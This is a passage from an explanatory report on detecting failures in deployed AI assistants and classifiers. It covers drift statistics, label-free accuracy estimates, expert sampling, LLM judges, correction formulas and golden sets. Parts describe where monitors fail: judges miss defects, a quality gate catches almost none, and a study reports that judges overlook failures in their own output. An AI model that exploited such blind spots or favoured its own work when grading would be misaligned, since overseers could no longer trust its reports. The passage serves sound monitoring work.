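Analysts usually read a PSI below 0.10 as little change, 0.10 to 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as a significant change that calls for action. By this rule the bank would do nothing. Ba objects that the thresholds have no statistical basis, because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of questions and categories. If nothing has changed, the quantity

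(n · m / (n + m)) · PSI

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the numbers of questions in the two periods and r is the number of categories. With five categories, it exceeds 9.49 by chance in 5% of comparisons. The chatbot's value is 2,500 · 0.0365, or about 91, so the mix of questions has almost certainly changed.

When traffic is light, the fixed thresholds cause false alarms. With five categories and only 100 questions in each period, the PSI exceeds 0.10 by chance in about 29% of comparisons. With 5,000 questions in each period, any PSI above 0.0038 is statistically significant, but many changes of that size are too small to matter, so a busy office has to decide how large a change to investigate.

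Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Testing many quantities at once has a similar effect. Ba simulated 20 quantities, five of which had really changed, and found that 26% of the detected changes were false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets stricter thresholds when there are many tests, reduced this to 5% and still detected 91% of the real changes.

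The index becomes infinite when a category occurs in only one of the two periods, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out. This happens whenever people start asking about something entirely new. For data with small categories, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that is always finite.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare the lengths of an assistant's answers in two periods. For every length x, it takes the share of answers with at most x words in each period, and D is the largest difference between the two shares. Suppose 60% of answers had at most 80 words in the reference week and 45% do now. If the gap is no wider at any other length, D is 0.15. With 5,000 answers in each period, D would exceed about 0.027 in only 5% of comparisons if nothing had changed, so the answers have clearly become longer,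 possibly because the supplier replaced the model.

Topic and length leave out most of what a text contains. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest comparison measures the distance between the average embeddings of the two periods, but it misses changes that cancel out in the average. Nearest-neighbour tests compare individual texts. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools a reference sample with a second sample and counts the reference items whose nearest neighbour is also from the reference sample. If the samples are alike and equally large, about half of the reference items should meet this condition, and a much higher share means that the samples differ. *ASK-NN* developed the test to compare prompts with responses, but an office could apply the same count to texts from two periods.

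Condensing the data before testing can make changes easier to detect. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting artificial changes in several datasets. A two-sample test worked best when they first passed the data through an already trained classifier.

### Drift without failure, and failure without drift

These tests detect changes in the traffic, which may make the answers worse, make them better or have no effect on them. Suppose the bank's chatbot gets 2% of balance questions wrong and 8% of all the others. The shift towards balance questions in the table would then lower its overall error rate from 6.5% to 6.0%. An alarm would be a false warning of failure, even though the questions had changed.

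Large operators have not fully solved this problem either. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that monitors inputs to an application with hundreds of millions of users. To protect privacy, it compares structured descriptions of the questions, not their text. The descriptions carried some information about user satisfaction, but the paper leaves for future work how they relate to live quality measures.

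In the benefits office, the answers get worse while the traffic stays the same. Questions about the reporting period still make up 2% of the total, so they add nothing to the PSI. The lengths and embeddings of questions and answers don't change either. None of the tests would find a difference beyond chance on day 1 or day 100.

A change in the law can show up indirectly in the questions claimants ask. If news reports led twice as many claimants to ask about reporting, the topic's share would rise from 2% to 4%. With all other topics combined into one category, the PSI would be 0.014. That is far below 0.10, but with 5,000 questions in each period, the increase would be well beyond chance. An analyst who looked into it might find the new law. The office cannot rely on this, because many rules change without publicity.

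### What unlabelled data cannot settle

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this difficulty is general. An analyst who knows the complete reference distribution P(X, y) and the complete recent distribution of inputs P(X) can work out an arbitrary classifier's recent accuracy if and only if some assumption about the change leaves just one possible recent P(y | X). Collecting more unlabelled data does not remove the need for this assumption, because the proof already supposes that the analyst knows the full distribution of inputs.

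At the benefits office, for example, the questions, documents and answers are the same whether or not the law changed on day 0, so any error rate calculated only from these is also the same. But the true error rate is 6.9% if the law changed and 5% if it did not, so the calculated rate must be wrong in at least one case.

Researchers often assume either covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. Under label shift, the mix of right answers changes, but cases with the same right answer look as they did before. The choice affects the estimate. Suppose 10% of claims are fraudulent, and the office's fraud score marks 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. It then marks 17% of all claims and is wrong about 11% of them. One month, the share of marked claims rises to 24%:

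- Under label shift, fraud has become more common. To produce 24%, fraudulent claims must now make up 20% of the total, and the error rate is 12%.
- Under covariate shift, marked and unmarked claims are each fraudulent as often as before, and there are simply more of the marked kind. The error rate is 14.5%.

The office cannot tell from the marks alone which estimate to believe. Garg and colleagues construct a similar case and conclude that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of change.

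### Estimating accuracy from confidence and disagreement

With a suitable assumption, an organisation can usefully estimate a classifier's accuracy. The simplest estimate is its average confidence. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, then its average confidence over recent traffic equals its expected accuracy. But calibration often fails to carry over to new kinds of data, which makes the estimate wrong.

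Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed, needs only a confidence threshold to estimate the error rate. Suppose the office has graded 1,000 of its fraud score's past decisions and found 110 errors. It sets the threshold so that 110 of the graded decisions have confidence below it, say at 0.62. These need not be the 110 wrong decisions, because only the number has to match. If 15% of later decisions fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 15%.

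A third method trains two models on the same data with different random settings and estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which they disagree. Training two models takes twice as much computation as training one.

Garg and colleagues tested these methods on data for which they knew the true accuracy. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, after they had calibrated the models on the original data:

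| Recent data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected or altered in style | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, kinds absent from training | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Average thresholded confidence gave the most accurate estimates in every row, but all three methods did much worse on kinds of living things that the model had not seen in training. An organisation faces the same problem when a new group of customers arrives, which is also when it most needs a good estimate.

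The errors are large compared with the 1.9-percentage-point rise in the benefits office's overall error rate. A steady bias would matter less, because the office could watch for changes in the estimate. But an outdated rule leaves the model as confident as before, and two models that read the same outdated page will agree.

### D3M: an alarm for harmful change only

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, NeurIPS machine learning conference, 2025) presents a three-step method that checks only whether a classifier has become worse. The method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), is meant to raise an alarm when a change in the inputs harms accuracy, but not when the change is harmless.

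1. Train: The developers train a classifier whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. Sampling from this range yields many slightly different sets of predictions. The average over the range gives the classifier's own prediction.
2. Calibrate: The software draws a batch of m cases from data that the developers held back from training, together with K alternative sets of predictions for them. For each set, it calculates the share of cases in which the alternative differs from the classifier's own prediction, and it records the largest share, φ. Many repetitions show how large φ normally gets.
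3. Deploy: The software calculates φ in the same way for m recent cases and raises an alarm if the result exceeds, for example, 95% of the calibration values.

In symbols, with ȳᵢ for the classifier's own prediction in case i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the k-th alternative:

φ = maxₖ (1/m) · Σ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

Suppose a batch has 50 cases and φ stays at or below 0.16 in 95% of the calibration rounds. If one alternative differs from the classifier on 11 of the 50 cases in a recent batch, φ is at least 0.22 and the alarm sounds. The idea is that the alternatives mostly agree on familiar cases and diverge on unfamiliar ones, where the classifier is also more likely to be wrong. Calibration and deployment need no labels, and the deployed monitor does not need the original training data, which privacy rules may prevent an organisation from keeping.

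The hospital experiments used a model that predicts whether a patient in general internal medicine will die within 14 days. The researchers trained it on records from before 2018 and applied it to records from each later half-year. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. The patient data had changed, however, and Nguyen and colleagues report on the project's web page that monitors based on the distance between distributions flagged the same periods heavily.

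To create a harmful change, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in growing numbers of patients over 85. Performance dropped clearly, and both D3M and the other methods detected the change more often as the share of older patients grew. In the hospital data, D3M therefore raised fewer needless alarms than the other methods but was no better at finding real deterioration. The only harmful change in these data was this extreme one, which the researchers had created themselves.

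Detection from small samples was uneven. With a permitted false-positive rate of 10%, D3M detected harmful changes at these rates on three public datasets:

| Dataset | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Newly collected photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Heart disease records from other hospitals (UCI) | 38% | 25% | 69% |

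On the heart disease records, results varied widely between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. An older method, Detectron, detected 82% of the changes in those records, but it needs the training data and has to fine-tune a model during monitoring.

Nguyen and colleagues' proof that disagreement reveals deterioration assumes that the right answer to each case stays the same, which means it does not cover concept drift. D3M also needs its special last layer, so it does not yet work for a language model that classifies cases by following a prompt. The benefits office could try D3M on its fraud score but not on its assistant.

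### Entropy Sentinel: estimates from token probabilities

In January 2026, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro first published a method for monitoring language models based on their summaries of token entropy. A small classifier trained on graded answers estimates the quality of each response from its entropy figures. Averaging these estimates over a slice, such as one topic, gives the estimated quality of that slice. The method uses the 20 most probable tokens at each position and needs no second language model once the classifier is trained.

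The researchers first tested it on ten mathematics and science benchmarks with nine open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. They trained the classifier on one easy and one hard benchmark and estimated accuracy on the other eight. The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. For eight of the nine models, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at least 0.90.

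The choice of graded examples mattered more than the classifier's design. The typical error fell from 20–27 points with one training benchmark to 6–16 points with four. Average thresholded confidence, applied to a single well-chosen entropy figure, did as well as Entropy Sentinel on the easy-and-hard pair and better over all training sets. But it handles only right-or-wrong labels, whereas Entropy Sentinel can also learn from graded scores.

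The second test came closer to everyday use. It covered 1,300 turns from challenging real user requests in 11 categories, including creative writing. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 10, and the classifier had to predict the average score of each category after training on the other ten. The results differed greatly between models:

| Model | Correlation on science benchmarks | Correlation with the judge on user requests |
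|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.98 | −0.22 |

For the last five models, the confidence interval included zero. The test covered only 11 categories, so the intervals are wide, and some of these models may have a moderate relationship that it could not confirm. The result for Ministral 3 3B is still a warning, because its estimates were excellent on science questions and useless on ordinary requests. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could not explain why the models differ, and advise testing the method on the model and traffic it will be used on.

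Both experiments compared different slices, such as two subjects or two kinds of request, and neither followed one slice over time to see whether the estimate fell when quality did. Changing the prompt, the temperature (how random the answers are) or the answer format can shift the entropies without affecting quality, so the researchers recommend retraining the classifier after such changes. An office that edits its assistant's instructions therefore has to recalibrate its monitor at the same time as it wants to check whether the edit did any harm.

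### A direct test of early warning

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether three signals that can be measured without knowing the right answers give early warning of failure as a conversation grows long. For example, a caseworker might enter a household's income and expenses over dozens of messages, asking for a new total each time. If the model gets one total wrong and builds on it, its later replies can be fluent and consistent with one another but wrong.

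Şenol had a model answer the same message several times and calculated the signals from its responses, without needing to know the right answer. Consistency is the share of pairs of final answers that agree, and stability is how similar the wording is. To measure coherence, a language-inference model checks for contradictions between successive steps of the reasoning.

The first study used 48 mathematics problems, each split into four to nine pieces that the user revealed one at a time. The model saw either the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, or only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own replies. Mistral-7B fell from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout fell from 96% to 85%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

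Before the final turn, none of the signals had a detectable relationship with failure. After controlling for the model, the turn, the information revealed and the length of the conversation, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.02. Consistency could be measured for only 29 of the problems, so a small relationship could have been missed. Şenol also compared the two conditions by measuring how often the model was ready to answer without its earlier replies but still asked for more information when it had them. This measure predicted a gap at the final turn only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.63. The gap at the turn before that was a slightly better predictor, at 0.67, which suggests that the measure recorded a delay already under way.

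In the second study, Şenol built much longer dialogues, of 100 turns each, about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory procedures and project milestones. Each turn contained a report of some events and a question, and a program calculated the exact answer. Şenol adjusted the difficulty to each of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and ran 30 dialogues with each. For comparison, the models also answered the same questions using a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation.

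Given the full conversation, all three models answered roughly 60% of the first five questions correctly, but only about 10% of those after turn 20. Given the summary instead, their accuracy averaged 65–71% over turns 21–100. Harder questions cannot explain the drop, because it also occurred in dialogues that stayed easy throughout. In those dialogues, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full conversation and 82–86% with the summary.

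The signals for GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete repeated answers, changed far less:

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

As the answers got worse, stability rose and coherence barely changed. Consistency fell only after most of the accuracy was lost, and between turns 6 and 15 it rose while accuracy halved. Şenol's explanation is that a model working from a wrong total can reason from it coherently and repeatedly. A dashboard showing these three signals would have looked reassuring while accuracy collapsed.

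Şenol then applied standard alarm rules to the signals, which add up or average small changes over time. To count as an early warning, a signal had to set off an alarm before one based on the true accuracy did, keep false alarms at the permitted rate, and do both across models. No signal met all three conditions. With the full conversation, the collapse began before a monitor could collect data for a reference period, so even the dialogues meant to represent normal operation were failing.

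The monitors had a better chance in the dialogues with a correct summary, because accuracy fell there only when Şenol made the questions harder. In a follow-up analysis with a fixed reference period, the coherence alarm detected 5 of 18 such dialogues each for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3, and 8 of 18 for Gemma 3. Where both alarms sounded, the coherence alarm came first in 3 of 5 dialogues for GPT-4o-mini, 0 of 2 for Llama-3 and 1 of 7 for Gemma 3. A single conversation of 100 turns is too short to reveal anything but a very large drop, even to a monitor that has the right answers, which explains part of the difficulty but not why stability moved in the wrong direction.

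The experiments used only tasks with exact numerical answers, which makes them narrower than most office conversations. The models were modest, partly because even the hardest questions were too easy for a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B. Current frontier models might keep track of a long conversation much better, and the study cannot show whether their failures would be equally hard to notice. It also examined decline within a conversation, not across thousands of separate questions.

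Şenol did not test token entropy or semantic entropy. The experiments had not collected the token probabilities needed for the first, but a monitor could have calculated the second from the repeated answers. Either might have given a warning that the three signals did not. Another untested option is to ask the model the same question again without the conversation history, or with a verified summary in its place, and compare the two answers.

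## Grading a sample and asking questions with known answers

An organisation can check a sample of its system's recent answers or ask the system questions with known answers. Either way, it learns within hours or days whether those answers are right, without waiting for appeals or complaints. A supervisor at the benefits office who compares an answer about the reporting period with the current law can find the failure on day 0, if the sample includes such an answer.

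### What 50 graded answers reveal

In a simple random sample every answer has the same chance of selection, so the share of wrong answers in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole stream. The estimate is rough when the sample is small. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which for a share p among n graded answers is

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

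With z = 1.96, an interval of this kind contains the true rate in about 95% of samples.

| Answers graded | Found wrong | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 (6%) | 2.1% to 16.2% |
| 200 | 10 (5%) | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 3.8% to 6.5% |

Only the largest of these samples rules out an error rate of 6.9%, the office's rate after the law changes. When the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 50 contains no wrong answers 7.7% of the time. An alarm can add up evidence from many days, so it does not depend on a single sample.

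Random sampling also covers small topics poorly. Questions about the reporting period make up 2% of the traffic, so a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a set number of answers from each topic. If the supervisor grades ten answers about the reporting period and all ten are wrong, the failure is obvious whatever the overall error rate is.

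To estimate the overall rate from such a sample, the office has to weight each slice by its share of the traffic:

overall error rate = Σ Wₕ · pₕ

Here Wₕ is the share of slice h and pₕ is its error rate. Suppose the supervisor also grades 40 answers on other topics and finds two wrong. The unweighted error rate is 12 out of 50, or 24%, but the weighted rate is 0.02 · 100% + 0.98 · 5% = 6.9%. Stratification takes more grading, since an office with 50 topics needs 250 grades to check just five answers on each. It also helps only if the failure falls within a slice that somebody has defined.

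### When graders disagree

Expert grades contain errors too. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) is a study of an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Reviewers raised 147 suspected problems in one batch of test conversations. A second check, with instructions to refute them if possible, confirmed 85.

Narrow questions produce more agreement. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), people compared two answers and decided whether one was better, and they agreed in 92–100% of cases. Such percentages can mislead when errors are rare. Two graders who each mark a random 5% of answers as wrong will agree 90.5% of the time, mostly because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

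κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two graders, 92% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.16. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports 0.84 for the same rate of agreement, using a coefficient that sets chance agreement at one half. An office that compares its graders with published figures needs to know which coefficient those figures are based on.

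Two graders can agree and both be wrong. For example, two supervisors who remember the old reporting period will both approve "30 days", so graders need the current law in front of them.

### Judge models and their blind spots

Judge models make it affordable to grade every answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the cost of grading 1,000 answers at roughly $1,000 or more for people and $10–50 for a judge model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described judges that compare two answers and judges that score a single answer. Single scores suit monitoring better, but they may shift when the judge model changes, and an office could mistake this for a change in its assistant.

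*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge's verdict as a function of two inputs:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the answer and C is the context given to the judge with it. If C contains the outdated page, the judge will approve "30 days", just as a groundedness check does. It could reject the answer if C contained the new law instead.

Published agreement rates give only a loose idea of which errors a judge will catch. GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, according to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). If 5% of answers are wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with the correct grades 95% of the time but finds no errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove more generally, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, that an agreement rate of r still allows a bias of up to 1 − r in the estimated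 score.

Sensitivity and specificity describe a judge better. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. It recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs, a sensitivity of 87%, and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs, a specificity of 97%.

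Zhang and colleagues found much lower sensitivity in the ordering assistant. The system's automated quality gate caught two of nine recurring problems that human reviewers had confirmed, and later none of 23 confirmed defects. It caught few problems that depended on several turns of a conversation, such as an item that the customer never added to the cart. The underlying judge model had detected many of these problems. In 220 conversations it wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation, but its marking scheme had no category for them, and it filed 113 under "brand voice". The gate also did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the software broke down or a fixed rule was violated. An office should check how its software uses the verdicts it already gets before buying a better judge.

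Judges may also favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the output was their own. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of coding tests, but it was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code by unrelated models. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

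Researchers disagree about how much of this is self-preference. A model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer to it is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies but replaced each judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, the judges' uncertainty about which answer was right accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues report a bias after controlling for difficulty, but they used newer models and other tasks, so the two findings are hard to compare directly.

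Hiding an answer's author from the AI judge is a simple precaution against bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when judges graded blind. Labelling an answer as the judge's own or another's shifted the scores, even when the label was false. Using a judge from a different supplier also helps, though perhaps less than a buyer would hope, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, regardless of supplier.

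A warning in the judge's instructions can reduce some biases. Authority bias, for example, is the tendency to trust an answer because it cites an authority. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), adding a description of this bias to the instructions raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on test cases for it from 0.510 to 0.748. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 0.95 on three of seven types of bias without any warning.

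### Correcting the judge's count

If the office knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct its estimate of the share of wrong answers for the judge's errors. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models.

Let θ be the true error rate and a the apparent rate, meaning the share of all answers that the judge marks as wrong. These include the wrong answers it catches and the right answers it rejects by mistake:

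a = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

a = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the office's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. On a normal day, it catches 200 of the 250 wrong answers and rejects about 238 of the 4,750 right ones. It therefore reports an error rate of 0.80 · 0.05 + 0.05 · 0.95 = 8.75%. The correction recovers the true rate:

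θ = (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%

In practice, the office has to estimate both properties from answers that experts have also graded. When most answers are right, a small mistake in the specificity can greatly distort the estimated error rate. If the true specificity were 97%, the judge would mark 6.85% of answers wrong, and an office that still assumed 95% would calculate an error rate of 2.5%, half the true rate.

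Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than the error rate in the expert-graded sample alone. By their formula, if the true error rate is 5%, the judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 96% each. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, was accurate enough for the correction to improve precision there, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

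The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. A judge that guesses has a J of 0, so the formula divides by zero. Zhang and colleagues' gate had this problem because it flagged nothing.

J can also change with the model whose answers the judge grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying one model's calibration to both can make the worse model look better and make that result look reliable, as happened in one of Fiedler's case studies. An office that replaces its assistant's model therefore needs experts to grade some of the new model's answers, so that it can recalibrate the judge before comparing error rates.

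The correction remains valid when the error rate changes, but Lee and colleagues stress that this holds only if the judge flags the same shares of right and wrong answers as before. A change in the law breaks this condition if the judge is given the old library. The judge still flags 196 of the 245 other wrong answers and about 233 of the 4,655 right ones, but it treats the 100 outdated answers as right and flags only about five of them. The apparent rate is now 8.68%, which the formula corrects to 4.9%. The office's estimate has therefore fallen slightly, although the true error rate has risen from 5% to 6.9%.

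### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference takes the error rate from fresh human grades and uses the judge to make it more precise. In its weighted form, the estimate is

θ̂ = h + λ · (M − m)

where h is the error rate that experts found in a random sample, m is the rate that the judge reported for the same sample, and M is the rate that it reported for all the other answers. The weight λ determines how much influence the judge has.

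Suppose experts grade 200 of a day's answers and find 13 wrong, or 6.5%. The judge flags 22 of the same 200, or 11%, but only 8.75% of the rest. The sample probably contains more wrong answers than usual, by chance, so the estimate should be lower than 6.5%. For this judge, the best weight is about 0.43:

θ̂ = 6.5% + 0.43 · (8.75% − 11%) ≈ 5.5%

If the sample is random, M and m differ only by chance, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The weight also affects precision, and with λ = 1, as in the original version of the method, this judge would make the estimate less precise than the experts' grades alone.

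*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human grades saved is approximately the squared correlation between human and machine scores. The office's judge has a correlation of 0.58 with the truth, so it saves about a third of the grading. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can save at most half of the grading if it is no better at the task than the model it grades. This is common when an organisation uses one of the best available models.

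Gao and colleagues tested the method on human ratings of machine translations. With one language model as the judge, 95% confidence intervals based on machine scores alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Intervals based on both machine scores and human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time, and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. But with very few human ratings, the usual statistical test can produce too many false positives.

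After the law changes, a random sample of 200 answers contains about four with the old reporting period. Experts who check the current law mark these as wrong, and their grades stand even though the automated judge approved the answers. The human grades have to come from the period the office wants to assess, since last month's grades can't show whether answers reflect a law that changed this week. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds an alarm on the same combination of human and automated grades.

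### Choosing which answers to grade

An office can find more errors per hour by grading the answers that look suspicious. Suppose experts grade 20% of the answers that the judge flags and 1% of the others, about 133 a day. On a normal day, around 30% of the graded answers are wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, the office has to count each graded answer as 5 answers if it was flagged and as 100 if it wasn't. A single error among the unflagged answers then adds two percentage points to the estimate, so the estimate varies widely from day to day.

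This approach also works less well for errors that the judge approves. After the law changes, the targeted sample contains about two outdated answers a day, compared with 2.7 in a random sample of the same size.

*MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) describes a method for a similar problem with classifiers. The method scores how unusual recent inputs are, ranks the score against all previous ones, and asks an expert for labels more often when the score is high. It keeps a minimum labelling rate because accuracy can fall while the inputs look normal. On eight data streams, including spam emails and photographs of faces with and without masks, it balanced labelling effort and accuracy better than labelling at fixed intervals. It also did better than requesting labels only after an input alarm, which was sometimes worse than the fixed schedule. At the benefits office, the minimum rate would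 determine how soon an expert sees an outdated answer. The theory behind the method assumes gradual change, whereas laws usually change overnight.

Most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier results do not influence which answers people label next. Extensions published since 2024 relax this assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), for example, uses previous votes to choose which two models people compare next, and still produces valid confidence intervals for the ranking.

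### Known-answer questions

A known-answer question is one with an agreed correct answer that the office puts to the live system at intervals. Engineers call a collection of these questions a golden set. Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change, covering each main use and known weak points. For systems that retrieve documents, the set should also include questions that the documents can't answer, to test whether the system reports that the answer is missing.

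In Commey's own experiment, two small open models worked on three kinds of task, with 30 cases each. A seemingly harmless edit, adding generic rules to the user's prompt, reduced one model's passes on a retrieval task from 26 to 9. Stricter instructions about the output format improved both models' results on a data extraction task. Someone who tested only extraction would have approved an edit that harmed retrieval.

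A drop of 17 cases is far beyond ordinary variation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged test suite typically changed the result by at most one case, though the paper did not study this variation in detail. An office can measure its own variation by running its test suite several times before changing anything.

Suppliers sometimes change a model without announcing it, so the questions also need to be asked on a regular schedule. *Detecting OpenAI & AI Provider Issues in Under 10 Minutes*, Salesforce's own account by Chang and Iyer, reports that the company sends test prompts to its AI providers every minute. It also reports that the monitoring system cut incident response time from over an hour to 5–10 minutes. These prompts monitor the health of the service, so finding misleading answers would also require an answer key. For the benefits office,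 asking 100 questions a day would add only 2% to the traffic. The questions should go through the same system that caseworkers use, because a separate test copy may have a different document library.

Questions with known answers can miss a failure if the answer key is out of date. On day 0, the key and the assistant both give "30 days" for the reporting period, so the assistant passes. If somebody changes the key to "10 days", the next run reveals the failure, even if no caseworker has asked about the reporting period yet. An office can make that correction more likely by recording the legal source of every answer and assigning one person to follow changes to those sources. If that person also maintains the library, one missed announcement can leave both the key and the library out of date.

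A fixed set of questions also becomes outdated as people start asking about different things. If nobody was asking about self-employment when the office compiled the set, it contains no questions on that subject. Developers who repeatedly adjust the assistant to pass the set may also do little to improve its answers to other questions. The office can reduce both problems by adding recent questions and hiding some of the set from the developers.

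### Comparing an old version with a new one

When the office plans a change itself, it can run a replay before everyone depends on the new version, putting a few hundred stored questions through both the old and new versions. Most answers will differ only in wording, so experts can concentrate on those that differ in meaning. Suppose that among 200 questions, the new version gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 3 of the old one's errors. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time.

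Asking both versions the same questions makes the comparison more precise. In Gao and colleagues' translation data, giving the two systems different texts increased the variance of the human comparison by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

In parallel running, both versions answer each live question, but caseworkers see only the old version's answers. This extends the comparison to topics that have come up since the office stored its test questions, though the office has to run two systems. If the assistant is an agent, the office also has to prevent the new version from acting, or both versions might change the same case file.

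In a gradual release, a small group of users gets the new version first. If 5% of the office's questions go to a new version that is wrong 10% of the time, it gives 25 wrong answers a day, compared with 500 after a full release. The office should choose the group at random and compare it with the remaining users over the same days, so that a sudden rise in difficult claims affects both groups and isn't mistaken for a fault in the new version. The comparison also misses errors that affect both versions, such as wrong answers about the reporting period after a change in the law.

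The methods therefore differ in which of the four causes of failure they can reveal:

| Method | Inputs change | World changes | Component changes | People use the system differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts grade a random sample | Yes | If they check current facts | Yes | If they consider how the user will read the answer |
| Judge model grades everything | If it can judge the new questions | If it receives current facts | Yes | Rarely |
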